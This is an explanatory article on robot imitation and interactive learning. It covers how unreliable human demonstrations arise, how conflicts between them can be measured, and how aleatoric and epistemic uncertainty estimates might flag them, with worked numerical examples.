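# Using Uncertainty Estimates to Detect Unreliable Human Input in Robot Learning

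## How people teach robots, and why a reliable teacher is assumed

In robot learning from human input, people teach a robot a task instead of programming it. A person may steer a robot arm through the task, take over the controls when the robot goes wrong, or press a button to approve or disapprove of what it has just done. A learning algorithm then fits a neural network to these signals. This is practical because someone who can load a dishwasher will find it much easier to demonstrate the job than to write control code for it. But people make mistakes while teaching, and they contradict themselves and each other. Some researchers try to detect these bad inputs using the network's estimate of its own uncertainty.

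In robot learning, the state is what the robot observes at one moment, such as the angles of its joints and a camera image. The action is what it does next, such as a small movement of the gripper or a change of steering angle. A policy is the function, now usually a neural network, that maps states to actions, and teaching the robot means adjusting that network until the robot can do the task. A training input is a single piece of teaching from a person, such as a demonstrated action, a correction, a rating, or a choice between two attempts.

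### Copying demonstrations

The simplest method is behavioural cloning. The teacher performs the task, often by remote control, and the software records a pair $(s_i, a_i)$ of state and action at every time step. What follows is ordinary supervised learning, the procedure by which a network also learns to label photographs. The algorithm adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ until its outputs lie close to the recorded actions. For continuous actions a common measure of the mismatch is the squared error:

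$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

Every pair has the same weight in this sum, no matter who produced it or how carelessly. When the data contain several different actions for one state, the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average. Suppose a driver passes the same spot ten times, holding the wheel straight nine times and jerking it hard to the right once. If the software records straight as 0 and hard right as 1, on a scale from −1 to 1, the best-fitting policy will steer 0.1 to the right at that spot on every lap.

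Cloning has another weakness, even with a flawless teacher. The policy trains on states that the teacher visited, but once it controls the robot, its own actions determine which states come next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the worst case. Suppose the task lasts $T$ steps and, on the states the teacher visited, the policy picks a different action from the teacher's with probability $\epsilon$. The chance of at least one mistake is then at most $T\epsilon$. After that mistake, the robot may be somewhere the teacher never went, with no data to guide it, and every remaining step (at most $T$ of them) may go wrong as well. If each bad step adds at most 1 to the loss, the extra loss is therefore up to $T^2\epsilon$.

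A robot that makes one mistake per 1,000 steps would average 0.1 mistakes in a 100-step task if its errors were independent. The worst-case bound is 10. Some problems reach this bound, but in many tasks the robot makes fewer mistakes because it can often recover after drifting slightly.

Ross and colleagues encountered this problem in practice in a kart-racing video game, on a track floating in space where the kart can fall off at any point. A human expert steered with a joystick, and a simple linear policy was trained with squared error to steer from the game's images. More laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and a driver who stays on the track never shows how to get back from its edge.

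### Corrections while the robot acts

The remedy in the same paper is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the teacher's advice in the states that the learner itself gets into. It runs as a loop:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the algorithm trains a first policy on the recorded pairs.
2. The robot runs this policy and reaches new states, among them the ones that follow its own mistakes.
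3. For each of these states the teacher supplies the action that they would have taken there.
4. The algorithm adds the new pairs to all the old ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, after which the best policy on a validation test is the one to keep.

Step 2 can optionally use a weighted coin toss at each time step to decide whether the robot executes the teacher's action or its own, with the teacher's share shrinking from round to round. In the kart game, the teacher drove only in the first round. Each round added one lap, about 1,000 data points, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track.

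DAgger also comes with a guarantee. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total cost of running a policy and $\pi^*$ for the teacher. With enough rounds and enough data, the loop produces a policy $\hat\pi$ for which

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy, in hindsight, over all the states that came up during training. The factor $u$ is the most that one departure from the teacher's action can add to the remaining cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. The first term on the right is the teacher's own cost, so the inequality guarantees only that the policy comes close to the teacher. If the teacher is bad at the task, a policy can satisfy the inequality and be bad at it too. In a second experiment,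 with Super Mario Bros., Ross and colleagues used a near-optimal planning program with full access to the game's internal state as the teacher, instead of a person. This was a clean test of the algorithm, but it did not show how the algorithm performs with a fallible teacher.

Step 3 is awkward for people. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that humans control a machine well because they feel how it responds. Under DAgger, a person may turn the wheel and see the car do something else, because the novice policy is driving. When a coin toss decides who is driving, control flips back and forth, which the person experiences as a lag in the controls. People adapt to it, often by overcorrecting, so the recorded actions differ from the ones they would take if they were really driving. A competent driver can therefore produce poor training inputs because of the interface.

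HG-DAgger (the letters stand for "human-gated") gives the decision to the person. The novice policy drives until the human judges that the car has left the set of safe states. The human then takes over, brings the car back to safety with uninterrupted control, and hands it back. Kelly and colleagues write the rule with a switch $g$ that equals 1 when the human considers the state unsafe and 0 otherwise:

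$$\pi_i(x_t) = g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t) + \bigl(1 - g(x_t)\bigr)\,\pi_{N_i}(o_t)$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the human, $\pi_{N_i}$ is the novice policy in round $i$, $x_t$ is the full situation as the human sees it, and $o_t$ is the narrower observation the network receives. Only the pairs from moments with $g = 1$ enter the training data.

In the test, a car had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. All the methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 recorded actions, then trained for five more rounds of about 2,000 actions each. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds as the novice policy did more of the driving. Kelly and colleagues hypothesize that the human's labels were deteriorating by then.

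The researchers also tested HG-DAgger on a real car among simulated obstacles. The expert took over by turning the steering wheel and gave control back with a button. HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and behavioural cloning had one collision and six departures. These counts are small and come from only five obstacle layouts, and the researchers warn against reading statistical significance into them.

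HG-DAgger fixes the interface, but it still needs a person who can tell a dangerous state from a safe one and react in time. Kelly and colleagues rule the method out for tasks where nobody can do this. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025), a paper on corrective feedback, still assumes a teacher who can assess whether the robot's current action is suboptimal.

### Ratings and comparisons

Some tasks are too hard for a person to demonstrate, but the person can still judge how well the robot does them. For example, someone who cannot fly a helicopter may still see at once that it is flying badly. With evaluative feedback, the teacher rewards or punishes what the robot has just done, without showing what it should have done instead. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents the standard early example, TAMER, which was built for trainers who had no programming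 background.

TAMER learns to predict the trainer's approval. A function $H(s,a)$, unknown to the robot, gives the rating this trainer would award to action $a$ in state $s$, and the algorithm keeps an estimate $\hat{H}$ of it. At each time step, if a rating has arrived, the algorithm compares it with the predicted rating and corrects the model by a fraction of the difference. If no rating has arrived, it leaves $\hat{H}$ unchanged, because a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention. In either case, it then takes the action with the highest predicted approval, $\arg\max_a \hat{H}(s,a)$.

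People take time to react, so in fast tasks the learner has taken several more actions by the time a person presses a key to rate one. Knox and Stone therefore spread each rating over recent actions, weighting each action by how likely a person is to take that long to react. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, the learner acted about every 150 milliseconds, and each rating applied to actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

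Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines per game on average. The best autonomous methods of the time cleared hundreds of thousands, but only after thousands of games, and in the first three they cleared next to nothing. In Mountain Car, with nineteen trainers, the results depended on who was teaching. With the five best trainers, TAMER consistently beat both versions of an autonomous learning algorithm, and with the five worst it did somewhat worse than the stronger version. Knox and Stone sorted the trainers by results, so some gap was bound to appear. Their argument that the robot will explore enough different actions openly assumes "a good trainer", who punishes every undesired action until another looks better.

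A teacher can also state a preference by watching two attempts and picking the better one. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) recommends this method for people who lack expertise in the task. However, according to *Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback* (Celemin and Kober, 2023), ratings and preferences contain less information than a demonstration, so the robot tends to need more of them.

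### What a mediocre teacher costs

All of these methods assume the teacher is right or nearly right. Valletta (2020), in *Uncertainty-based Interactive Machine Learning*, calls this a primary assumption of the field, and Celemin and Kober speak of "perfect teachers (oracles)". In *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026), Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues still describe most imitation learning algorithms as dependent on high-quality demonstrations.

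Behavioural cloning assumes a reliable teacher because the algorithm learns only from the teacher's actions. Without a separate score for the task, it has nothing to check those actions against, so they are correct by definition. This assumption may be close to true in a laboratory where the researchers give the demonstrations themselves.

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which released the benchmark robomimic, contains the best-known measurement of what happens when the teacher is unreliable. Six people of differing skill steered simulated robot arms by remote control and gave 50 demonstrations each per task. Mandlekar and colleagues sorted them into two "better", two "okay" and two "worse" operators. They then trained policies on various mixtures of the demonstrations, using either plain behavioural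 cloning or a recurrent network, which also takes earlier observations into account. In the task Can, the arm moves a drinks can into a bin, and in Square it fits a square nut onto a rod. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Demonstrations used for training | Can, plain | Can, recurrent | Square, plain | Square, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from worse operators | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
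| 100 from better operators | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| 100 better and 100 worse | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| 100 better and 100 okay | 90.7 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| All 300 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 52.7 | 78.0 |

Doubling the data by adding demonstrations from the worse operators lowered the plain policy's score by 7 points on Can and 12 on Square. These figures are averages over three training runs, each scored at its best point, and the runs with mixed data on Square varied by almost 6 points, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable.

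The recurrent policy, however, improved from 66.0 to 73.3 on Square with the same extra demonstrations. People's actions depend on what they did a moment ago as well as on what they currently observe, and a network with memory can capture some of that dependence. Sojib and colleagues cite robomimic as showing that policies improve when the worst demonstrations are excluded. In the last two rows, the plain policy does improve, by 4 or 5 points, but the recurrent policy loses 4 points on Square. Demonstration quality still mattered for the recurrent policy, which reached 84.0 on Square with 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator, more than with all 300 from the mixed group.

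"Worse" in this dataset mostly means slow and clumsy. A smaller test covers plainly wrong teaching. One operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one that put the can in the bin and one that tossed it outside. The recurrent policy succeeded 70 percent of the time when trained on both kinds, compared with 92 percent on the clumsy operators' data. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that memory helps a good deal with awkward demonstrations and much less with contradictory ones. Researchers still use the six operators' recordings, and *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) tests a new learning method on 900 of them.

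Mandlekar and colleagues knew the operators' experience beforehand, so they didn't have to work out who the worse ones were. Usually there is no such label, and even a good operator has bad moments. Valletta starts from the intuition that a network's uncertainty about a state should be low where the training inputs agree and high where they conflict. A plain squared-error policy hides the conflict because it outputs only the average. A network that also estimates how far the recorded actions scatter around that average would give a high value where the driver jerked the wheel, and someone could then check the recording there. But a network can also be uncertain about a state because nobody has taught it anything there.

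## What makes a training input unreliable

Teachers can choose different correct actions or all make the same mistake, so agreement alone doesn't show whether recorded actions are correct. Suppose a teacher steers a small robot vehicle towards an obstacle ten times. Each time, the software records one steering action at the same spot in front of the obstacle: +1 for left, −1 for right and 0 for straight ahead. Here are three possible sets of recordings.

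| Case | Recorded actions | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | five +1, five −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | nine +1, one −1 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| C | ten 0 | 0 | 0 |

The variance is the average squared distance of the actions from their mean. In Case B, nine actions lie 0.2 from the mean and one lies 1.8 from it, so the variance is (9 × 0.04 + 3.24) / 10 = 0.36.

In Case A, the path is clear on both sides of the obstacle. The teacher went left five times and right five times, and every attempt worked. In Case B, a wall blocks the right-hand side. The teacher meant to go left every time but once pushed the stick the wrong way. In Case C, the teacher drove straight at the obstacle ten times, perhaps because it was hard to see in the camera image.

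A policy trained with squared error outputs the mean of the demonstrated actions. In Case A it therefore drives into the obstacle, which nobody demonstrated. In Case C it also drives into the obstacle, but there it is copying the teacher. In Case B it turns left at 80 percent of full steering, which may or may not be enough to avoid the obstacle.

### Good inputs that clash

The left and right turns in Case A are equivalent action choices, meaning different actions in one state that all solve the task. Chernova and Veloso (2008) observed that human teachers who face such a choice often pick arbitrarily and inconsistently. This breaks the common assumption in learning from demonstrations that every state has a single best action. Obstacles are one example of where these choices arise, and *Imitation Learning with Inconsistent Demonstrations through Uncertainty-based Data Manipulation* (Valletta,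 Pérez-Dattari and Kober, 2021) adds path planning and robots that can do the same job with their joints in more than one configuration.

None of these inputs is wrong on its own. If someone deletes all the turns in one direction from Case A, the policy learns to pass on the other side. Valletta and colleagues did roughly this with a real robot arm. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because 500 left turns and 500 right turns still average to 0.

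The problem is also hard to spot from the policy's output. Valletta trained a network on points in a two-dimensional space. Points near the border had a target value of 0, while those in the central region had a mix of +1 and −1. The network predicted values close to 0 throughout, so its output in the centre, where no target was 0, looked just like its output near the border, where 0 was correct.

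The same clash can arise between teachers who are each consistent. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) describes two people putting a nut on a peg. One moves the gripper across the table and then down to the nut, and the other moves it down and then across. Both ways work, and the people may not notice that they have chosen one. Gandhi and colleagues call this heterogeneity and distinguish it from suboptimality, where a demonstration is poor by some objective standard.

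If one teacher always passes the obstacle on the left and another always passes it on the right, their demonstrations conflict only when pooled. A record of who gave each demonstration would be enough to separate them, but it would not help in Case A, where a single teacher keeps switching sides.

Clashing styles can also harm policies that can represent several actions for one state and so don't have to average them. Gandhi and colleagues report that these policies fail when a few demonstrations in a new style arrive after the first round of training. The retrained policy follows the old style for most of the task and then switches to the new one in a small region, often with catastrophic results. Gandhi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only a third of demonstrators gave compatible demonstrations without being prompted with videos or specific subtasks.

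### Inputs that are wrong in themselves

The slip in Case B is a different matter, because steering into a wall is wrong no matter what else is in the data. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, write a recorded action as the action the teacher meant plus an error:

$$a = a^* + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim P(\cdot \mid s)$$

Here $a^*$ is the intended action, and $\epsilon$ is an error from an unknown distribution that can differ from state to state. As recordings at one state accumulate, their mean approaches $a^*$ plus the mean error. Errors that average to zero therefore cancel out, and any others leave a bias. In Case B, the intended action is +1, and the error is −2 once and 0 nine times. The mean error is −0.2, so the policy learns an action of 0.8.

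Slips like this are common. Sagheb and Losey give the examples of missing the puck in air hockey and pressing the wrong button on a joystick, and they list inattention, physically demanding tasks and confusing controls among the causes. Sojib and colleagues collected demonstrations from five people aged 31 to 61 with no gaming or technical background. They made many mistakes without being asked to, partly because long tasks tired them. Many of the recordings were so corrupted that policies trained on them often never succeeded. For the tests on a physical robot, two of the researchers imitated common user errors instead, because letting novices make real ones posed safety risks, but these researchers already knew which errors they were looking for.

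Clumsy demonstrations are harder to classify because they still complete the task. The teacher may overshoot the goal and come back, or take a longer route than necessary, so some actions are worse than others available in the same state. A policy that copied these actions exactly would still do the job, but slowly. Most of the trouble comes from mixing clumsy demonstrations with good ones. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the slow operators' demonstrations to the good ones, the plain policy's success rate fell.

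Sagheb and Losey treat clumsiness and slips as the same kind of error. Their algorithm, Counter-BC, assumes that the teacher meant some action within a radius $\Delta$ of the recorded one, and it looks for a simple, consistent policy within those limits. This is reasonable for clumsiness. If nine actions are +1 and one is +0.6, a radius of 0.4 is enough to read the tenth as +1. But reading the −1 in Case B as +1 would require a radius of 2, which is the whole steering range, so any action could then be read as any other. Sagheb and Losey warn that policies may drift further from what the teacher showed as the radius grows.

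In Case C the error is the same every time, so more demonstrations only make the policy reproduce it more faithfully. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, call this kind of error structured, as opposed to random. They contrast their approach with an earlier method that models a bad teacher as picking actions uniformly at random. Unlike random errors, which scatter, a shared bad habit produces recordings that cluster together, much as skilled demonstrations do.

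Their model of demonstrator $i$ is a mixture:

$$\rho_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\,\rho^{*}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\,\rho^{\mathrm{sub}}(s,a)$$

The term $\rho^{*}(s,a)$ is how often the optimal policy produces a given state-action pair, $\rho^{\mathrm{sub}}(s,a)$ is how often a bad policy shared by all the demonstrators produces it, and $\alpha_i$ is demonstrator $i$'s expertise. If one demonstrator has an expertise of 0.05 and another 0.15, a pair that only the optimal policy would produce is three times as common in the second demonstrator's data. The algorithm uses such differences by training a classifier to predict which demonstrator each pair came from. It can work even when nearly all the data are bad. In the hardest benchmark setting, every demonstrator's expertise was between 0.05 and 0.15.

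The method works only if the demonstrators differ in expertise, so it fails if they all make the mistake equally often. After sorting the pairs into two groups, it also needs an expert's answer on at least one example to tell which group is good. Some information must come from outside the recordings. Sojib and colleagues supply it by assuming that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones.

### Good actions with the wrong label

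Training data can be wrong even when the teacher demonstrates the task correctly. *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) studies recordings in which the language instruction doesn't match the robot's movement. For example, a robot opens an oven, but the label reads "close the oven". Because the movement itself is fine, these recordings look plausible and pass the usual quality checks. The mismatch matters less when there is only one thing to do in a scene, because the policy can often ignore the instruction. Holk and colleagues found that correcting the labels helped most where language was necessary to tell the tasks apart.

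Feedback can also be matched to the wrong moment. Sagheb and Losey mention input delay as one source of bad demonstrations, and Knox and Stone spread each rating over several recent actions for a similar reason. If a vehicle moves at one metre per second and the steering signal arrives 0.3 seconds late, the software pairs the left turn with a state 30 centimetres too close to the obstacle, where the turn may be useless even though it was correct for the earlier state. With a constant delay, all ten recordings are late by the same amount, so they agree with each other, as in Case C. If the delay varies, the same spot gets some left turns and some zeros, so the data conflict even though the teacher did the same thing every time.

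A related problem arises when the teacher knows something missing from the recorded state. According to Breazeal (2006), people who don't know how the robot learns may give demonstrations that make sense to another person but are insufficient or incomplete for the robot. Suppose the teacher swerves left to avoid someone standing on the right, just outside the camera's view, and swerves right the next time because that person has gone. The recorded states are identical, but the actions are opposite. Both actions were correct, and deleting either one would not supply the missing information.

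### Measuring conflict

In several of these situations, the recordings contain a conflict, meaning that two or more training inputs give clearly different actions for the same or nearly the same state. Outside robotics, Grillo, Mello Román and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Adjacent inputs with different labels and hardness in supervised learning* that classification algorithms generalise considerably worse when similar inputs are likely to have different outputs.

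"Clearly different" and "nearly the same" are vague, but Ledesma, Ibarra-Manzano and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Data Sets With Learning Conflicts for Machine Learning*, proposed a way to put a number on them, which Valletta applied to demonstrations. The first step is to rescale every component of the state, and the action, to run from 0 to 1. For two recordings $i$ and $j$, the distance between their states and the conflict value are then

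$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\bar{x}_{ik}-\bar{x}_{jk})^2}, \qquad c_{ij} = |\bar{y}_i-\bar{y}_j|\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the rescaled state with its $K$ components, $\bar{y}$ is the rescaled action, and $s$ is a width that the user chooses. The first factor of $c_{ij}$ measures how far apart the actions are. The second is a Gaussian weight that equals 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as the states move apart.

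If the input is a left turn in one state and a right turn in another state 0.1 away, the rescaled actions are 1 and 0, so they differ by 1. With $s = 0.1$, the weight is $\exp(-0.01/0.02) = \exp(-0.5)$, and the conflict value is about 0.61. If the states were 0.3 apart, the conflict value would be only 0.01.

Valletta's thesis includes a minus sign in the exponent of the weight formula but omits it from the combined formula. This is almost certainly a typing error, because Valletta specifies a weight between 0 and 1 that peaks at distance zero. Without the minus sign, the same pair would score 1.65 and the score would increase with distance, so a left turn at one end of a course would conflict most with a right turn at the other end. Anyone who copies the combined formula into code without restoring the sign will get wrong scores.

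In the obstacle example, all ten states are the same, so every weight is 1. In Case A, each left turn has a conflict value of 1 with each right turn. In Case B, the slip has a conflict value of 1 with each of the nine left turns. In Case C, the actions do not differ, so the first factor and every conflict value are 0, whatever the width. Without the obstacle, ten zeros would have been the correct demonstration, and the conflict values would have been the same.

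A high conflict value doesn't show which of the two inputs is wrong, if either is. Valletta scores each recording by its largest conflict value. In Case B, that gives all ten recordings a 1, because each good left turn conflicts with the slip. Averaging each recording's conflict with the other nine works better here, since the slip gets 1 and each left turn gets 0.11, while every recording in Case A gets 0.56. But this is a majority vote, so it can flag a recording that isn't a mistake. If there were no wall on the right and the teacher simply preferred the left, nine left turns and one right turn would produce the same numbers.

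The distance can also be misleading. Suppose the state consists of 100 numbers, one of which is 1 if there is a wall on the right and 0 otherwise. Two states that differ only in this number are 0.1 apart. Turning left in one and right in the other may be correct, but the pair still gets a conflict score of 0.61 at a width of 0.1. A smaller width would lower this score, but it would also lower the scores of real conflicts between states that are close but not identical.

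Sojib and colleagues also check whether a demonstration passes through unusual states or ends in a different place from most others, because some faults never show up as a conflict between single actions.

The conflict value is also slow to compute, because every recording has to be compared with every other. $M$ recordings make $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, so 10 recordings make 45 pairs, and the roughly 20,000 actions in the HG-DAgger driving test would make about 200 million. Doubling the data roughly quadruples the work. Valletta found that computing the conflict value typically took longer than training a network to estimate uncertainty. The conflict value is the same every time it is computed, whereas a network's estimate depends partly on chance during training. But it exists only for states in the dataset, while a trained network can produce an estimate for any state, including those the robot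 hasn't reached yet.

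## Noise in the data and gaps in knowledge as two kinds of uncertainty

Conflicting recordings and missing recordings cause different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, dice) comes from spread in the training data at a given state, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge) comes from a lack of training data about a state, and more data there reduces it.

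*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), the field's standard survey, illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. She can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 percent, or she can put it at 20 percent and be very unsure of that figure because she has little data. More records could easily change the 20 percent estimate but could hardly change the 50 percent one. The five left turns and five right turns in front of the obstacle resemble the 50 percent forecast.

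### Splitting the variance

Suppose $M$ networks have learned the same task from the same demonstrations. For a state $s$, network $m$ gives an expected action $\mu_m(s)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(s)$, its estimate of how far the recorded actions scatter around that expected action. To combine them, imagine picking one network at random and then drawing an action from its prediction. The law of total variance gives the spread of the result:

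$$\mathrm{Var}(a \mid s) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(s)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\mu_m(s)-\bar\mu(s)\bigr)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $\bar\mu(s)$ is the average of the networks' means. The formula follows from writing the variance as the mean of $a^2$ minus the square of the mean of $a$. For a single network, the mean of $a^2$ is $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$. Averaging this over the networks and subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ gives the average of the variances plus the variance of the means.

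The table applies it to two networks in two states.

| State | Means | Variances | Average variance | Variance of means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting recordings | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Never visited | 0.8 and −0.8 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The totals are similar, so a threshold of 0.5 flags both states. But in the conflicting state, almost all the uncertainty comes from the recordings, so someone should review them. The unvisited state has no recordings to review, and the networks have extrapolated in opposite directions.

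The variance of 0.1 in the unvisited state is also an extrapolation, because the data contain no actions from that state. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, quote a finding by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori that aleatoric estimates are unreliable far from the training data, where a network may output the same variance everywhere. A low variance is therefore evidence of consistent teaching only in states that the teacher has covered. Valletta and colleagues rely on this condition when they use the estimate to find conflicts in explored states, where they take the epistemic part to be negligible.

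### Discrete actions

Some robots choose from a list, such as "grasp", "push" and "wait", and the network gives each action a probability. Squared distances between such actions mean little, so the usual measure is entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

Entropy is 0 when one action has all the probability and 1 bit when two actions have half each. With $\bar p$ for the average of the networks' probabilities, the total again has two parts:

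$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(a;m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term is the mutual information between the action and the network that produced it. It measures how much the action alone reveals, on average, about which network that was. If all the networks give the same probabilities, the action reveals nothing about its source, so the term is 0.

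*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, contrasts an ensemble whose members are all undecided with one whose members are each confident of a different answer. Suppose two networks choose between left and right. If both give 50 percent to each side, the average entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0. If one gives 99 percent to left and the other gives 99 percent to right, the average entropy is 0.08 bits and the mutual information is 0.92 bits. The two measures add up to exactly 1 bit in both cases, so the total alone cannot distinguish them.

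Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that the choice between variance and entropy as a measure of uncertainty follows from how one scores mistakes. They define uncertainty as the loss someone should expect, given their beliefs, after choosing the best available action. If the loss is squared error, uncertainty is the variance. If the task is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, uncertainty is the entropy.

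The choice between entropy and variance matters for a robot that steers. If a teacher splits evenly between steering at 0.9 and 1.0, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for an even split between hard left (-1.0) and hard right (1.0). The variance is 0.0025 in the first case and 1 in the second. Only the variance distinguishes the teacher's harmless inconsistency from the kind that may cause a crash.

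### A test on conflicting labels

Valletta checked on a small synthetic dataset whether the two kinds of estimate respond to the right problem. The data were about twenty points based on the curve $x \sin x$, and the four at the right-hand end conflicted with one another. Valletta compared three methods:

- The conflict value was high for those four points and much lower for the rest.
- A mean-variance network, which outputs both an expected value and a variance, was highly uncertain in the same region and confident elsewhere.
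- An anchored ensemble, in which a penalty ties each network's weights to their own random starting values, showed no rise in uncertainty at the conflicting points.

Valletta concluded that epistemic estimates do not capture conflicts and left them out of the rest of the project.

All the ensemble's members minimise squared error on the same points, so where the labels are +1 and −1 they all settle on the average, 0, whatever their starting weights. The data determine this average well, so the variance of the members' means is close to zero. The mean-variance network has a second output that learns the squared distance between the labels and that average, which is 1 here. So the test, which consists of plots for one tiny dataset, mainly checks that the methods do what their formulas imply.

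The two causes are harder to separate when data is scarce. Suppose each network instead learned from its own sample of $n$ recordings with a variance of 1. The variance of their means would be about $1/n$, which is 0.1 for ten recordings and 0.001 for a thousand. Noisy teaching would thus make the networks disagree at first, but they would come to agree as more of it was added. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) treats noise and locally scarce data as two sources of epistemic uncertainty and proposes estimators to distinguish them. A state where the ensemble disagrees may therefore contain conflicting recordings as well as too few of them.

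### What counts as irreducible

The definitions depend on whether more data would help, and most of the criticism starts there. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss. People normally treat the result as chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than by guessing. The uncertainty that looked aleatoric is then epistemic, so the distinction is clear only within a chosen model.

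Robot demonstrations have the same problem. If a teacher swerves left for a person outside the camera's view, and right once that person has gone, a policy that receives only the camera image has aleatoric uncertainty because the same view is paired with two different actions. A wider camera would resolve the conflict by making the two situations different states with one action each. More driving with the old camera would not resolve it.

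A teacher's slip is also "irreducible" only in a narrow sense. If a teacher keeps pushing the stick the wrong way in one attempt out of ten, more demonstrations will not lower the variance, but someone can delete the slips or ask the teacher what they meant. Valletta and colleagues describe their method as decreasing an "otherwise irreducible" value by altering the dataset. Kirchhof and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots, where an ambiguous question looks like aleatoric uncertainty until the system can ask what the user means.

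The noise estimate also depends on the kind of model. Suppose the correct steering is 1 at position −1, 0 at position 0, and 1 at position 1, and the teacher demonstrates it perfectly. The best straight line through these points is flat at 2/3, with an average squared error of 0.22. A hundred more perfect demonstrations would leave the error at 0.22, so with a policy limited to straight lines, that error would be mistaken for permanent noise in the teaching, even though the teacher never contradicted themselves. A more flexible network would fit all three points, and its noise estimate would be zero.

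Kirchhof and colleagues describe two schools of thought about errors that arise because a model is too limited to fit the data. One counts these errors as aleatoric because no amount of data removes them within the chosen class of models. The other reserves the term for spread in the outputs at a single input, which excludes errors that a better model would remove. The second definition is more useful for finding bad teaching, since under the first we would blame the teacher for the network's limits. But a variance output is trained on the errors the policy makes, and it cannot be used by itself to determine whether they come from the teacher or from a poor fit.

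Epistemic uncertainty has a similar problem. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that two common ways of identifying it can give opposite answers. One uses the mutual information in the entropy formula, and the other counts as epistemic whatever uncertainty more training data removes.

Young's abstract counterexample can be illustrated with a warehouse vehicle. The vehicle trains in an empty aisle, where the teacher drifts left or right at random. A local rule determines which side to take when another vehicle approaches, but no other vehicle appears in training, and "keep left" and "keep right" are equally likely to be the rule. Knowing the rule would remove all uncertainty about which side to take, so none of that uncertainty is aleatoric. The mutual information between the rule and the correct action is 1 bit, and it stays at 1 bit no matter how many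 laps of the empty aisle the vehicle completes. One demonstration with an oncoming vehicle reduces it to 0.

Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from the kind that only data from elsewhere would remove. The kart-racing experiment by Ross and colleagues is close to the second kind, because the expert's laps did not include recovery at the edge of the track. If an expert occasionally strays towards the edge, more ordinary laps help, but slowly. In Young's model, if one recording in 10,000 comes from the informative state, the uncertainty barely falls until the dataset has thousands of recordings.

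If practitioners mean "reducible in principle, by some data", the contradiction goes away. Young accepts this but argues that practitioners' software often assumes the stricter version, for example when it responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source. This is a fair criticism of a robot that asks for another demonstration without making sure the demonstration will pass through the state it is uncertain about.

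Even with a fixed dataset, researchers disagree about how large the epistemic part is. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two, which in the obstacle example would be "always go left" and "always go right". Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of plausible models, because only two are left. A third group of researchers measures it by how much training data lies nearby, so they would need that information to say how high it is.

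### Replacing the two-way split

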